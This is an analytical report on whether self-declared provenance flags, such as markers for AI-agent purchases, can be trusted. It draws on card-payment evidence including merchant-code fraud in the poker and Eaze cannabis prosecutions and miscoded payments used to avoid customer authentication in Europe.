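# Can self-declared provenance flags on AI agent actions be trusted?

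## What a provenance flag is and who writes it

A provenance flag is a field in a message stating who or what originated an action. For example, an online order may carry a flag to indicate that an AI agent placed it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing or buying, for a person or firm. Similar fields existed before AI agents. Card payments carry a code for the seller's line of business, some financial exchanges require a tag on computer-generated orders, and many phone calls in the United States carry a signed statement about the caller's number. Usually the sender writes the flag, and may gain by falsifying it or leaving it out. In that case, how far the flag can be trusted depends on how much the sender gains by lying, how often someone checks, and what the sender loses if caught.

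Mastercard (2026) announced in January that an AI agent had bought tickets from Event Cinemas with a Commonwealth Bank of Australia debit card, one of Australia's first authenticated agent purchases on Mastercard's network. The agent ran on Matilda, a language model from the Australian firm Maincode, and the payments company IPSI processed the transaction. According to Mastercard, the cardholder's bank, the cinema chain and the chain's payment provider could all see that an agent had made the purchase.

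Mastercard did not say which fields carried that information, but technical documents from companies in this market show where it can appear. When the agent visits a shop's website, its request includes a line of text, the User-Agent, that names the visiting software. The agent's developer can put anything in that line. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, warn that senders can fake both this line and their network address. The agent can also add a digital signature and a tag that marks the visit as browsing or paying. Its own software writes both, and the shop, or Cloudflare acting for the shop, checks them. At checkout the agent can pay with an "agentic token" instead of the card number. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains that Mastercard enables these tokens only for agents it has registered, so the card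 network vouches for the agent. Other fields appear after the payment. Adyen's *Agentic checkout integration* describes a notice from the processor to the merchant with "extra agentic metadata", while under Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* the agent itself reports the completed purchase.

An agent can also buy the ticket without any of this by typing a card number into the ordinary checkout form. Mastercard's merchant guide, *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, includes a full agent checkout in its basic level of integration but adds signature checks only at the next level. At a shop on the basic level, an order without a flag could have come from a person or an agent.

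### The path of a card payment

The merchant first records the amount, how it took the card details, and whether the cardholder or the merchant started the payment. It sends this data to its acquirer, the bank or processor that connects the merchant to the card network and is responsible for the merchant's data. The acquirer adds what it learned when it signed the merchant up, including the merchant category code, four digits that identify the kind of business. Nearly everything the rest of the payment chain learns about the seller comes from these two parties.

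The card network, in this case Mastercard, passes the message on and sets the rules for its contents. Mastercard's *AN 5524 Cardholder Initiated Transaction and Merchant Initiated Transaction Indicators* (2022), a typical rule change, introduced an indicator for who initiated a payment. It also extended a European requirement to the rest of the world, under which acquirers must fill in the recurring-payment indicator on certain online payments. A network can easily check whether such a field is blank or holds a value that isn't permitted, but it is much harder to tell from the middle of the chain whether the value is true.

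The issuer, the bank that gave the cardholder the card, is the last to receive the message and approves or declines the payment within seconds. It has its customer's account history, but it knows little about the shop, or about who or what started the payment, beyond what the message carries.

If the issuer approves, money moves from the issuer to the merchant, minus fees. The merchant pays its acquirer a service charge, which includes interchange, paid by the acquirer to the issuer, and scheme fees, paid by the acquirer to the card network, according to the British Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into card-acquiring services* (2021). Interchange on US debit and prepaid cards totaled $34.12 billion in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. The interchange rate can depend on fields in the message, so what a field contains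 can change how much the acquirer pays the issuer, even when nobody commits fraud.

When a cardholder disputes a payment as fraudulent, the network's rules settle who pays. The issuer may reverse the payment and take the money back from the acquirer, which then collects it from the merchant. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss. In figures the Federal Reserve collected from 166 large debit card issuers, fraud in 2023 came to $17.63 for every $10,000 spent, though smaller banks' figures may differ. Merchants absorbed 49.9% of the losses, issuers 28.3%, cardholders 21.8% and the networks none. When the fraudster used card details without the physical card, as in online shopping, merchants absorbed 65.1%. For lost and stolen cards, issuers absorbed the largest share, 49.3%. Data about how the buyer used the card can therefore affect who pays, and the merchant's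 side writes much of that data.

Responsibility for agent purchases is less settled. Mastercard told Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, that cardholders would keep their current protections. When asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to its record of what the cardholder had authorised but did not name anyone.

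### Concealment and false claims

A sender can falsify a provenance flag in two ways. Concealment means leaving out or changing a flag that applies, as when an agent's order is made to look like a person's. A false claim means setting a flag that does not apply, as when a scraping program presents itself as a registered shopping agent.

Senders have a motive to hide a flag that brings burdens, such as extra checks, higher fees or refusals, and to falsely claim one that brings privileges. For example, a gambling site has a reason to hide its merchant category code from banks that decline gambling payments. In March, Visa (2026) reminded US acquirers and merchants that payments would qualify for its Digital Commerce Authentication Program only if the extra data they submitted met its quality standards. A merchant that wants to qualify but lacks the data has a motive to make it up.

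An agent flag can help or hurt an agent, depending on the shop. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's bot defences, which would give operators of other bots a reason to claim that status falsely. Other companies do not want agents at all. Information Age's *AI shopping arrives in Australia* reported the cinema purchase alongside news that a large technology company was pushing back against autonomous shopping agents. Operators who expect a site to block their agents have a good reason to leave the flag off.

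Concealment is usually harder to find than a false claim. A checker looking for false claims only has to examine the flagged payments, while concealed agent payments are mixed in with all the unflagged ones. If a million unflagged payments include 1,000 hidden agent purchases, a random check of 1,000 of those payments will turn up one hidden purchase on average.

### When lying pays

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), treated an offender as someone who weighs a gain against a possible punishment. Applied to a flag, the reasoning is short. Let g be the gain from a lie, p the chance of detection, and L the loss if caught, including any gain the liar must hand back. The lie brings in g every time and costs L with probability p, so on average it is worth g − p × L. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, lying pays when

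g > p × L.

Suppose each false flag on a payment gains the liar $1, and someone checks one payment in 1,000. If a check always exposes a false flag, the chance of catching a lie, p, is 0.001, and the penalty must exceed $1,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If half the checks miss the lie, the penalty must exceed $2,000.

The threshold is the same for a merchant that lies on every payment until a check exposes it. Exposure takes 1,000 payments on average, by which time the merchant has gained $1,000, so any smaller penalty leaves it ahead. If the merchant can process another 5,000 payments before anyone who can stop it learns of the finding, the penalty has to exceed $6,000.

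The Federal Reserve counted 100.7 billion debit and prepaid payments on US networks in 2023, so checking one in 1,000 would mean about 100 million checks a year. Facts that need a human inspector will be checked far less often. Automatic comparisons can run on every payment, though they test less. *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list of network changes from the card processor Marqeta, includes an example from American Express. From October 2026, an issuer can recover its losses when the merchant category code in the authorisation request differs from the code in the later message that collects the money. This catches a code that changed between the two messages, but not a false code that the merchant put in both.

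The alternative is a heavier penalty, which Becker noted can substitute for frequent checking at lower cost. But a penalty can't take more than the offender has. A shell company with only $200 faces an L of $200, however large the official penalty. To deter it from the $1 lie, a network would have to catch more than one in every 200 false flags.

The formula also leaves out honest error. Suppose a merchant accidentally sets the flag wrongly on one payment in 100. With one check per 1,000 payments and a $1,000 penalty, these mistakes cost it an average of one cent per payment. With a $100,000 penalty, they cost an average of $1 per payment, as much as the liar hoped to gain, and an honest merchant might sensibly stop accepting payments that need the flag.

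Repeat dealings also raise L without any new rule, because an acquirer that expects to work with Visa and Mastercard for decades risks far more than a single fine. A merchant that plans to disappear within months risks less than the penalties in the rulebook.

The probability p that a merchant's lie is caught depends on how hard someone chooses to look. The acquirer is best placed to inspect the merchant, but it earns fees on the merchant's payments and may lose the client if it finds a lie. If others bear the losses, the acquirer profits from not looking. The obvious remedy is to make the acquirer pay for its merchants' false data, but this works only if someone else can discover what the acquirer chose not to find.

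### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature is data showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a message and that the message has not changed since. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, the software computes a short string from the message and the secret key. Anyone can then use the public key to check the string against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, or if a different secret key produced the string.

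Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* applies this to shopping. The merchant rebuilds the signed text from the agent's request and uses the agent's public key to check the signature against it. A signature alone would not stop an eavesdropper from copying a genuine request and sending it again, so the scheme Lohe and Allen describe adds a random value for one-time use and an expiry time, which is one hour after signing in their example. Cloudflare rejects a request if a recent one had the same random value.

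A signature protects only the text it covers, which in that example is the site's name, the page's path and the signature's own settings. It does not cover the User-Agent line, so someone could change that line without invalidating the signature.

Visa tells merchants that the process ensures a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The mathematics supports the claim that a certain key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the source is trustworthy depends on what Visa did before it approved the agent, and on whether the developer has kept the secret key safe since then.

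A signature also cannot make a statement true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report. A cryptographic system can ensure that the report came from a particular website, but not that the website is right about the rain. The paper adds that a trustworthy source is often a good proxy for trustworthy data. The proxy is weaker when the source gains from a false answer. If a developer signs the statement "a person placed this order" for an agent's purchase, the signature is still valid. The signature does make the lie harder to disown, so it can raise the expected penalty if someone uncovers the lie and the key can be traced to a person or firm with something to lose.

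### How far card payments resemble agent actions

Card payments are a good place to look for evidence because their flags have been in use for a long time, payment volumes are large, and money depends on the flags. Cards accounted for 61% of all UK payments in 2023, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025). The people who write the flags have had time to learn how much they can earn from a false one, and the banks that lose money as a result have had time to respond.

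The comparison with merchants may fail first over who can be punished. A merchant is a person or company with a contract and a bank account. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an agent has no legal standing of its own. Its operator can also run many copies of it. Any penalty must fall on the developer, the user or the firm that runs the agent, and a message may not show which of them was at fault. The paper also cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat an agent as having its own identity, and 45.6% run agents on shared access keys. Others let agents use people's credentials, so the record attributes the agent's actions to a person even if nobody meant to deceive.

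The flag's meaning can also be unclear. Classifying a purchase can be harder than classifying a shop, which an inspector can visit to see whether it sells flowers. Sataua reports that Meta's agent Muse finds the product and works through the checkout but leaves the final approval to the user. Mastercard's framework separates agent-assisted purchases from autonomous ones, but two honest companies could still classify the same purchase differently.

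Agent payments may also be much smaller. In *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) expects Mastercard's agent tools to make possible payments of about 27 cents, which processing costs have so far made impractical. If a check costs $5 and the network checks one payment in 1,000, checking costs an average of half a cent per payment. The average US debit payment made without the physical card was $63.96 in 2023. Half a cent is less than 0.01% of that amount, but nearly 2% of a 27-cent payment.

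## Gambling and cannabis payments under false merchant codes

Many issuers refuse transactions from certain types of business, such as gambling, which gives those sellers a strong reason to hide their true merchant category code. Records from two American prosecutions show how sellers did this and the consequences they faced. Prosecutors charged online poker executives in 2011, and in 2021 a jury convicted two payment specialists who had worked for a cannabis delivery company.

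### How a merchant gets its code

In its *Merchant Data Standards Manual*, Visa (2025) requires acquirers to choose the code that best describes a merchant's main business, measured by annual sales, and says it can order a correction. Small sellers often sign up through a payment facilitator, a company that handles card payments for many merchants. The facilitator examines each seller and assigns the code. In both cases the merchant supplies most of the information, though the acquirer can compare it with the merchant's website and, later, with its sales.

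A merchant code can be wrong without anyone lying. Visa gives the example of a beauty salon with a day spa at the back. If the spa's sales overtake the salon's, the salon code no longer fits, and the owner must either change it or process the two businesses separately. An owner who doesn't follow the sales figures could easily miss that this has happened.

Online gambling businesses have much less room for honest error. A website that takes bets must put code 7995 on all its card sales, even if gambling is a sideline. If a customer buys cryptocurrency to load a gambling account, that payment must carry 7995 too, because the customer intends to gamble. Visa also tells acquirers to stop their agents from changing a gambling merchant's name between payments.

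A card-issuing bank can refuse every payment marked 7995, and some banks let customers turn on this block to stop their own gambling. The block relies on the same code, so a payment to a casino coded as a clothes shop gets through and harms the customer who asked for protection.

Visa classes online betting as "high integrity risk", along with online pharmacies, tobacco shops, adult sites, dating services and some cryptocurrency businesses. Acquirers must register these merchants and watch them more closely, and they usually charge them more. A gambling site that uses its true code may lose many of its customers' payments and pay extra for the rest, but it can avoid both problems by using a florist's code until someone notices.

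### The American rule that relied on the code

Visa and Mastercard began requiring a special code for internet gambling in about 2001, according to the U.S. government's *Verified First Amended Complaint* against the poker companies. Some American issuers then set their systems to decline any payment that carried it, and by October 2006 most US banks blocked the code, although no federal law yet required this. The banks had their own reasons to block it, as payment companies had seen unusually high losses on gambling, for example because customers claimed they had never authorised the payments (Federal Register notice, 2007).

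In October 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which bars gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. It also ordered the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to write rules for payment companies. Their *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008) sets out these rules, called Regulation GG, which cover cards, automated bank transfers, cheques, wire transfers and some money transmitters. Of these, only cards had a code that let a bank recognise a gambling payment while processing it. For bank transfers and cheques, the agencies relied mainly on banks to vet business customers when they opened accounts.

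The agencies gave card companies two model ways to comply, which were to vet merchants or to use codes. With codes, each request for approval includes a code, and the issuer or the network can refuse the payment because of it. The network also tests whether merchants code their requests correctly and looks for suspicious volumes. The agencies expected the vast majority of card companies to choose codes. An issuer could rely on the network's written statement that the network's system met the rule. An issuer that followed the network's procedures and refused every payment coded as gambling had therefore largely done what the rule required, even though gambling payments under other codes could still go through.

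The Federal Reserve and Treasury Department also described the main gap in this arrangement, which was that the rule did not bind acquirers outside the United States. Most internet gambling businesses that took cards used these acquirers, and the agencies thought these acquirers probably would not vet merchants for gambling. American issuers therefore had a legal duty to act on a code written by foreign acquirers, who answered only to the card networks and their own regulators.

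The agencies were most explicit about false descriptions from customers. They considered asking people who sent bank transfers to state what the money was for, but dropped the idea. In the Federal Register notice, they warned that a customer "may knowingly mischaracterize" a payment to avoid a block, and that the bank would generally be unable to tell. The same objection applies to merchants, who have far more at stake than a single gambler. But a merchant also has a lasting account, and its acquirer can inspect the business and the network can test it. The agencies relied on this when they called for testing.

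They rejected a government blacklist of gambling sites for a similar reason. Sites could quickly change the names under which they collected money, so the list would soon be out of date. They also removed fines from their examples of good procedure because commenters had found the passage confusing, but payment companies could still impose fines.

Mastercard told the agencies that many issuers refused all payments coded as internet gambling, including lawful ones, and horse-racing groups asked for a code of their own. The agencies left that decision to the card networks. If one code covers both legal and illegal betting, a licensed operator loses sales by using it honestly, so it too could gain by using a different one. Visa now has three more codes, 7800 to 7802, for certain American lottery and gambling payments, so issuers can accept these payments without accepting everything under 7995.

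The agencies expected the rule to cost the industry more than $100 million in its first year. Most institutions did not have to comply until June 2010, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Introduction* to the regulation. The poker companies started using false codes earlier, when the obstacle was the banks' own policy of refusing gambling payments.

### Poker deposits as flowers and pet food

In April 2011 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges in *United States v. Scheinberg* against eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, then the three largest internet poker companies in the American market. What follows is the government's account, and much of it comes from a civil complaint that was never tested at trial. Two of the payment processors involved later pleaded guilty (Justice Department, 2012). Ryan Lang had worked directly with senior executives of all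 three companies, and Ira Rubin had disguised poker payments as sales of clothing, jewelry and sports equipment.

In the card scheme, as the U.S. government describes it, associates of the poker companies created fake shops, including online florists and pet supply stores, and opened merchant accounts for them with banks outside the United States. When an American player paid money into a poker account, the charge went through one of these shops without the gambling code. The player's bank saw a purchase of flowers or pet food and approved it. Running one merchant's sales through another merchant's account is called transaction laundering.

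A second method used prepaid cards. A player loaded one from an ordinary credit card, which produced no gambling code, and then spent the balance at a poker site. The organisers commissioned fake websites and fake customer reviews to make the cards look useful for something else. The code on the first payment might have accurately described a prepaid card sale, but the card's purpose was disguised, and no check on that payment alone would have revealed it.

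The card networks often identified a false shop after a while and shut it down, so the poker companies kept replacements ready. An Absolute Poker document from late 2007 listed about twenty false shops in use at the time.

The networks' checks were therefore frequent enough to be a nuisance, but the companies lost little from each discovery. Prosecutors estimated that the companies kept a third or more of the money players deposited, by taking a share of almost every hand. Suppose a false shop cost $20,000 to set up and handled $10,000 of deposits a day. If the company kept one third, it would recover the setup cost in six days. To make such shops unprofitable through closures alone, a network would have had to find each one within that time.

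The disguise also caused other problems, which may have done more harm. Players did not recognise the names on their bank statements. According to a PokerStars document from May 2009, the company's payments might appear under more than 30 names at once, and a player could easily tell the bank he had never bought anything from a bicycle shop. Customers were disputing more payments as a result, which put the company's relations with its processors at risk. PokerStars changed its software so that each customer would always see the same false name where possible.

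As the networks' checks made card payments unreliable, the poker companies turned increasingly to electronic cheques, which take money directly from a bank account. These carried no merchant category code and did not pass through Visa or Mastercard. The companies still needed false shops, now to deceive the banks that opened the accounts. One, Green2YourGreen, supposedly sold environmentally friendly household products. It lasted a few months in 2009 before Citibank, Wells Fargo and other banks discovered the gambling and closed the accounts.

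The largest precise sums in the U.S. government's complaint come from this later stage. Intabill, an Australian processor, handled at least $543 million for the poker companies between mid-2007 and March 2009, and an Arizona processor handled more than $100 million in about six months. The complaint puts the total across all methods in the billions but gives no figure for miscoded card payments.

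The processors charged gambling companies far more than they would have charged an ordinary shop. Full Tilt paid its owners about $444 million between April 2007 and April 2011, although prosecutors said some of this was players' money. The gambling companies had to rely on processors whose business depended on lying. Intabill came to owe them tens of millions of dollars, and they sued another processor, Chad Elie, for allegedly stealing $4 million. When Full Tilt's payment channels broke down in 2010, it credited players with about $130 million that it never collected from their banks.

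After banks and courts had frozen several accounts, PokerStars and Full Tilt looked for banks that would take gambling payments knowingly. The Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011) describes an approach to SunFirst, a small Utah bank. Its vice chairman allegedly agreed in return for a $10 million investment in the bank, and also received a $20,000 "bonus". SunFirst then processed more than $200 million in payments. The bank knew what the payments were for, so an accurate flag would not have stopped them. The Federal Reserve and Treasury Department had refused to exempt small institutions from Regulation GG because they expected gambling businesses to seek them out.

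### Cannabis as dog products and face cream

The facts of the second case are firmer because it went to trial. Eaze, a California company, ran an app for ordering cannabis where state law allowed it. Cannabis remained illegal under federal law, and Visa and Mastercard did not permit payments for it. Hamid Akhavan and Ruben Weigand arranged for Eaze's customers to pay by card anyway.

The Justice Department's *Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million* describes the method. Akhavan led the scheme, and Weigand dealt with the acquirers, which were again outside the United States. They and others used shell companies to set up more than a dozen false merchants that claimed to sell dog products, diving gear, fizzy drinks, green tea and face cream. Each had a website, and the organisers faked visits so that the sites appeared to have customers. The payment codes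 included those for trucking, stenographic services, department stores, music shops and cosmetics.

The merchant codes for stenography and trucking do not match any of the shopfronts the Justice Department named. An acquirer or network that compared the codes with the websites might have noticed the mismatch, but that would have proved only that something was wrong, not that the shop was selling cannabis.

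The organisers worried most about Eaze's own customers. Someone who saw an unfamiliar diving shop on a card statement might call the bank and explain that the purchase had been cannabis, so the organisers tracked who had visited Eaze's site. If one of these people looked up the diving shop, the shop's website redirected them to a page connected with Eaze that explained the charge. A bank investigator who typed in the same address saw only diving gear.

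The scheme ran from 2016 to 2019, according to Law360's *SDNY Jury Convicts 2 Of Tricking Banks On Pot Transactions*. According to court records, gross proceeds were $156.2 million, of which Akhavan charged $17.2 million, or 11%, for his services. Eaze could take card payments for sales it would otherwise have had to make in cash or by other means, and the banks and card networks collected their usual fees. Eaze's former chief executive pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which cooperated with them, according to Ganjapreneur's *Former Eaze Consultants Sentenced to Prison*.

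Akhavan received 30 months in prison and Weigand 15. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, first ordered Akhavan to forfeit the full $17.2 million, then cut this to $103,750 because he considered the larger sum an unconstitutionally excessive fine. With a separate fine of $100,000, Akhavan would have paid about 1% of what he had charged. An appeals court sent the forfeiture order back to Rakoff, who restored the penalty of about $17 million in January 2024 (Huffman, *$17M Eaze Penalty Casts Dark Shadow on Cannabis Credit Card Payments*). Even that roughly equals the amount Akhavan charged, so most of the deterrent in this case came from prison.

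Another case suggests that courts take victims' losses seriously when they punish this kind of lie. The Justice Department's *CEO Of CardReady LLC Sentenced To Seven Years In Prison* concerns Brandon Becker, who created false merchant accounts for a telemarketing fraud that took more than $19 million from people who had been promised debt relief. That was about an eighth of the cannabis total, but Becker's sentence was nearly three times as long as Akhavan's. Eaze's customers, unlike Becker's victims, had received what they paid for.

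Wirecard, a German payments company that had handled gambling payments since its early years, also came up at the Eaze trial. Lee (2023), in *After Eaze Weigand Got 15 Months Akhavan Forfeiture Reduction Vacated*, reported that a cooperating witness had mentioned Jan Marsalek, a senior Wirecard executive. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Its collapse shows the risk of trusting a payment company's own statements, but it is weak evidence about merchant codes because it came from missing cash.

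### Did the banks care?

Akhavan and Weigand's main defence was that the banks had lost nothing and would have approved the payments anyway. If that were true, the false code would have been unimportant, and the case would provide little evidence about whether flags can be trusted.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, Akhavan and Weigand (2023) argued that a card payment does not show which product the customer bought, so cold medicine appears only as a pharmacy purchase. They said that banks did not tell customers cannabis was forbidden, did not punish those who bought it and did not return the fees. They also said that banks had approved tens of millions of dollars in payments that openly named Eaze, and that Visa had shown its partners, including issuers, a slide on the revenue to be made from cannabis.

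The jury convicted Akhavan and Weigand, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The court said a jury could conclude from bank officers' testimony and the banks' written rules that issuers would not knowingly have processed cannabis payments, and would have relied on the kind of information the defendants had falsified.

That settles the legal question, but the test was fairly undemanding. Prosecutors had to show that the truth would be reasonably likely to influence a bank's decision. They did not have to show that a false code had changed the outcome of any particular payment, or that the defendants meant to harm the banks. Prosecutors could meet this test even if the bank never checked a code.

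In the poker case, most American banks had programmed their systems to refuse the gambling code before Congress acted. Doing so lost them fees, which is better evidence of concern than a written policy. No comparable block appears in the cannabis case, and if banks did approve so many payments under Eaze's own name, their screening for cannabis was weak.

On the other hand, Eaze probably wouldn't have accepted a middleman's charge of 11% if it could have taken cards openly, since ordinary online shops pay a few percent. Setting up false merchants, faking visitors and redirecting customers was also a lot of trouble to go to if nobody used the merchant information. Evidently somebody in the chain would have stopped the payments if they had been labelled correctly. It may have been the networks and acquirers more than the issuers, since Visa and Mastercard prohibited cannabis and an acquirer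 would have had to sign up Eaze under its real name.

The issuers probably worried about being seen to process cannabis payments, but cared much less about finding them. When Rakoff reduced the forfeiture, he observed that the banks had made money. But the appeals court held that the scheme had also exposed them to liability, as Lee reported from the resentencing in *After Loss in Eaze Bank Fraud Trial Akhavan Hit With $17M Forfeiture*. Like an acquirer, an issuer in that position earns its fee as long as the false code remains in place, so it has little reason to investigate a flag that looks harmless.

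### Checking a code by buying something

In a test purchase, the investigator starts with the seller instead of searching through payments. She finds a site that offers poker or cannabis, pays with a card whose records she can see, and checks the merchant name, acquirer and category code recorded for the payment. If she paid a casino and the record shows a florist, the code is false. Checking 50 suspect sites once each takes about 50 orders.

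Between 2016 and 2019, an investigator could have exposed a false merchant by placing one order with Eaze and reading her own card statement. Redirecting customers protected the scheme from investigators who started with the diving shop's website, but it would not have prevented this check.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) used the method on a larger scale, attempting 120 purchases of drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software from shops that advertised through spam email. Banks authorised 76 of them, and 56 resulted in a completed charge. Three acquiring banks served more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Many of the goods were illegal, but the sellers mostly used the correct merchant codes, such as the pharmacy code for an online pharmacy. The researchers suggested that a likely reason was the heavy fines card networks impose on acquirers for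 hiding risky merchants under harmless codes.

Fines may well matter, but the poker companies' acquirers presumably faced them too. The sellers' incentives also differed. Most American issuers refused payments marked as gambling, but they had no reason to refuse all pharmacies, since most are lawful. An illegal pharmacy could use its true code and still be paid, so it had little to gain from a false one. Even an accurate code gave the issuer no warning in these cases, because it shows the type of business but not whether the business has a licence. The sample is also small and covers only sellers who relied on spam.

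In *Priceless*, McCoy and colleagues (2012) followed payments for counterfeit drugs and software over two years. During that time, brand owners made test purchases to identify the sellers' acquirers, then complained to the card networks. Sellers lost their merchant accounts as a result, and some responded by trying to screen out test buyers.

The method works only if the investigator knows that the seller exists and can pass as a real customer. Each purchase also reveals only one account. PokerStars could have more than 30 names in use at once, so an investigator would have had to buy repeatedly, and some of the accounts she found would have closed before anyone acted on her report.

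When a false code is discovered, Visa and Mastercard fine the acquirer, because their contracts are generally with acquirers and not merchants. The acquirer passes the cost on if the merchant can pay. An acquirer that expects to stay in the network for years therefore has a reason to check new merchants closely. The poker companies' processors approached SunFirst and other small banks because those banks were in financial trouble. A bank that may fail within the year needs the income more and has less reason to fear a fine.

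Acquirers also share a blacklist called MATCH, a database run by Mastercard that lists merchants whose accounts an acquirer has closed for reasons such as laundering or excessive fraud. Other acquirers must search it before they sign up a new merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. Few acquirers will take a listed merchant, so for a genuine shop a listing can be worse than a fine.

A blacklist entry means much less for a false shop, because it names a company that its creators always expected to abandon, and they have another ready with a clean record. Entries also name a merchant's owners, which helps if the same people apply again, but organisers can put other people's names on the forms. The Federal Reserve and Treasury Department gave much the same reason when they rejected a public list of gambling sites in 2008. A blacklist works against someone who needs to keep a name,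 but the poker companies had arranged their payments so that the names on them did not matter.

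## Card payments marked to avoid customer authentication

Besides the merchant category code, a card payment carries fields that record how the order arrived and who started the payment. These fields help determine whether the customer must prove their identity. Under the EU's revised Payment Services Directive, people who pay online normally have to pass strong customer authentication, a check with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Most online shops use the 3-D Secure protocol to connect the customer to the card issuer for this check. Some customers give up at that point, so a merchant can have a reason to skip the check, for example by marking an online purchase as a telephone order or as a payment that the merchant started itself.

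### Why some payments need no authentication

The European requirement covers electronic payments that the payer starts. Mail and telephone orders fall outside it because someone who posts an order form or reads a card number to a hotel receptionist has not started the payment electronically. Authenticating these orders would also have been hard. According to the Banque de France's *Fraud prevention measures on remote card payments outside 3-D Secure* (2024), technical standards allowed it in theory, but nobody did it in practice.

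A merchant-initiated transaction is a card payment that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement, with the cardholder absent. For example, a gym may collect its fees overnight, when members aren't present to authenticate. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* explains that these payments fall outside the customer authentication requirement because only the merchant initiates them. The member must still authenticate once, when agreeing to the later payments, and no exemption applies to that step.

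The law also exempts some payments that fall under the requirement, such as small or low-risk purchases. If a shop requests an exemption through 3-D Secure, the issuer can refuse and ask the customer to authenticate. The issuer can't do that with a subscription fee, because the customer isn't there. A false marking therefore removes the legal duty to authenticate and makes it seem pointless to ask the customer.

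### Mastercard's markings

In Mastercard messages, data element 48, subelement 22, subfield 5 shows who initiated the payment. Data element 61, subfield 4 records the cardholder's presence and takes the value 4 for recurring payments. The French card network CB has its own codes, including 22 for orders by post or email.

The 2022 values for the first field begin with C if the cardholder initiated the payment and M if the merchant did.

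| Value | Type of payment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C101 | Purchase that stores a card or uses a stored one | A shopper saves a card for later purchases |
| C102 | First of a series with regular dates and varying amounts | First monthly utility payment |
| C103 | First of a series with regular dates and a fixed amount | First payment for a newspaper subscription |
| C104 | First instalment | First $250 for a $1,000 television |
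| M101 | Unscheduled payment under an agreement | Top-up when a road-toll account runs low |
| M102 | Later payment of a varying amount | Next month's utility bill |
| M103 | Later payment of a fixed amount | Next month's newspaper subscription |
| M104 | Later instalment | Each remaining $250 for the television |
| M205 | Partial shipment | Goods from one order leave on different days |
| M206 | Delayed charge | Hotel minibar bill after check-out |
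| M207 | No-show charge | Penalty for cancelling a booking too late |
| M208 | Resubmission | New attempt after the account lacked funds |

A payment counts as cardholder-initiated when the cardholder is "actively participating" in the transaction, whether or not the card is stored. Mastercard gives the example of ordering a ride, which is cardholder-initiated because the customer is asking for the service at that moment.

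It is less strict about extra purchases. Suppose a customer pays $10 a month for a streaming service and one month also rents a film for $3.99. The service can combine the two into one merchant-initiated payment of $13.99, marked M102, or charge the film separately as either merchant-initiated (M101) or cardholder-initiated (C101). The customer chose the film in every case, so an honest merchant can mark the same click either way, and an inspector could not call M101 on a film rental false. It will be even harder to tell whether a payment is merchant-initiated or cardholder-initiated when an AI agent buys something hours after its user asked for it.

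### Online purchases under the wrong marking

In June 2024 France's Observatory for the Security of Payment Means, chaired by a deputy governor of the Banque de France, adopted a plan for payments outside 3-D Secure. It had found that merchants "sometimes diverted" mail and telephone orders, and internet payments outside 3-D Secure, from their proper use. These merchants processed ordinary online purchases as one of these payment types to avoid authentication. The Banque de France did not say how often this happened or name any merchants.

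A merchant that falsely marks a payment to avoid authentication generally bears the loss if the customer reports it as fraud, but the false marking can still be profitable. Suppose authentication would cost a shop 2% of its sales. On €100,000 of orders, that is €2,000 in sales, or €400 in profit at a 20% margin. If skipping authentication leads to €300 in fraud refunds, the shop is still €100 better off.

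Merchants who set out to steal have more to gain. The Banque de France warned that a merchant could use card details from earlier genuine sales to submit payments for goods that don't exist. The merchant may have emptied its account before the refund claims arrive.

Europe-wide figures also suggest a problem, though not necessarily fraud by merchants. In 2024 banks reported 26% of remote card payments without strong authentication as outside the requirement for "other" reasons, in addition to the 22% reported as merchant-initiated. Some belong in the "other" category, such as payments that involve a bank outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). But the EBA and ECB considered the share high given the guidance they had already issued, and called for further investigation into whether the industry was applying the law correctly. Banks' reporting errors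 may be part of the problem, since the two authorities had to remind them that telephone orders do not belong in the "other" category.

### What the fraud rates measure

The most recent French figures, which cover cards issued in France, come from the OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025*, published in September 2026.

| Type of payment | Fraud per €100,000 in 2024 | Fraud per €100,000 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
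| Mail and telephone orders | €271 | €322 |
| Merchant-initiated | €314 | €222 |
| Other unauthenticated internet payments outside 3-D Secure | €495 | €486 |
| Through 3-D Secure, without strong authentication | €54 | €52 |
| Through 3-D Secure, with strong authentication | €92 | €85 |
| All internet card payments | €155 | €124 |

The EBA and ECB found about €120 of fraud per €100,000 of remote merchant-initiated payments across the EEA in the second half of 2024, down from €150 in the first half. The rate was €160 for the "other" category and €80 for payments exempted as low-risk. The average for all card payments that year, including those in shops, was €33. The French rate for merchant-initiated payments in 2024 was more than twice the European one. Banks in different countries may classify disputes differently, and the EBA and ECB caution that some of the data they receive is misclassified.

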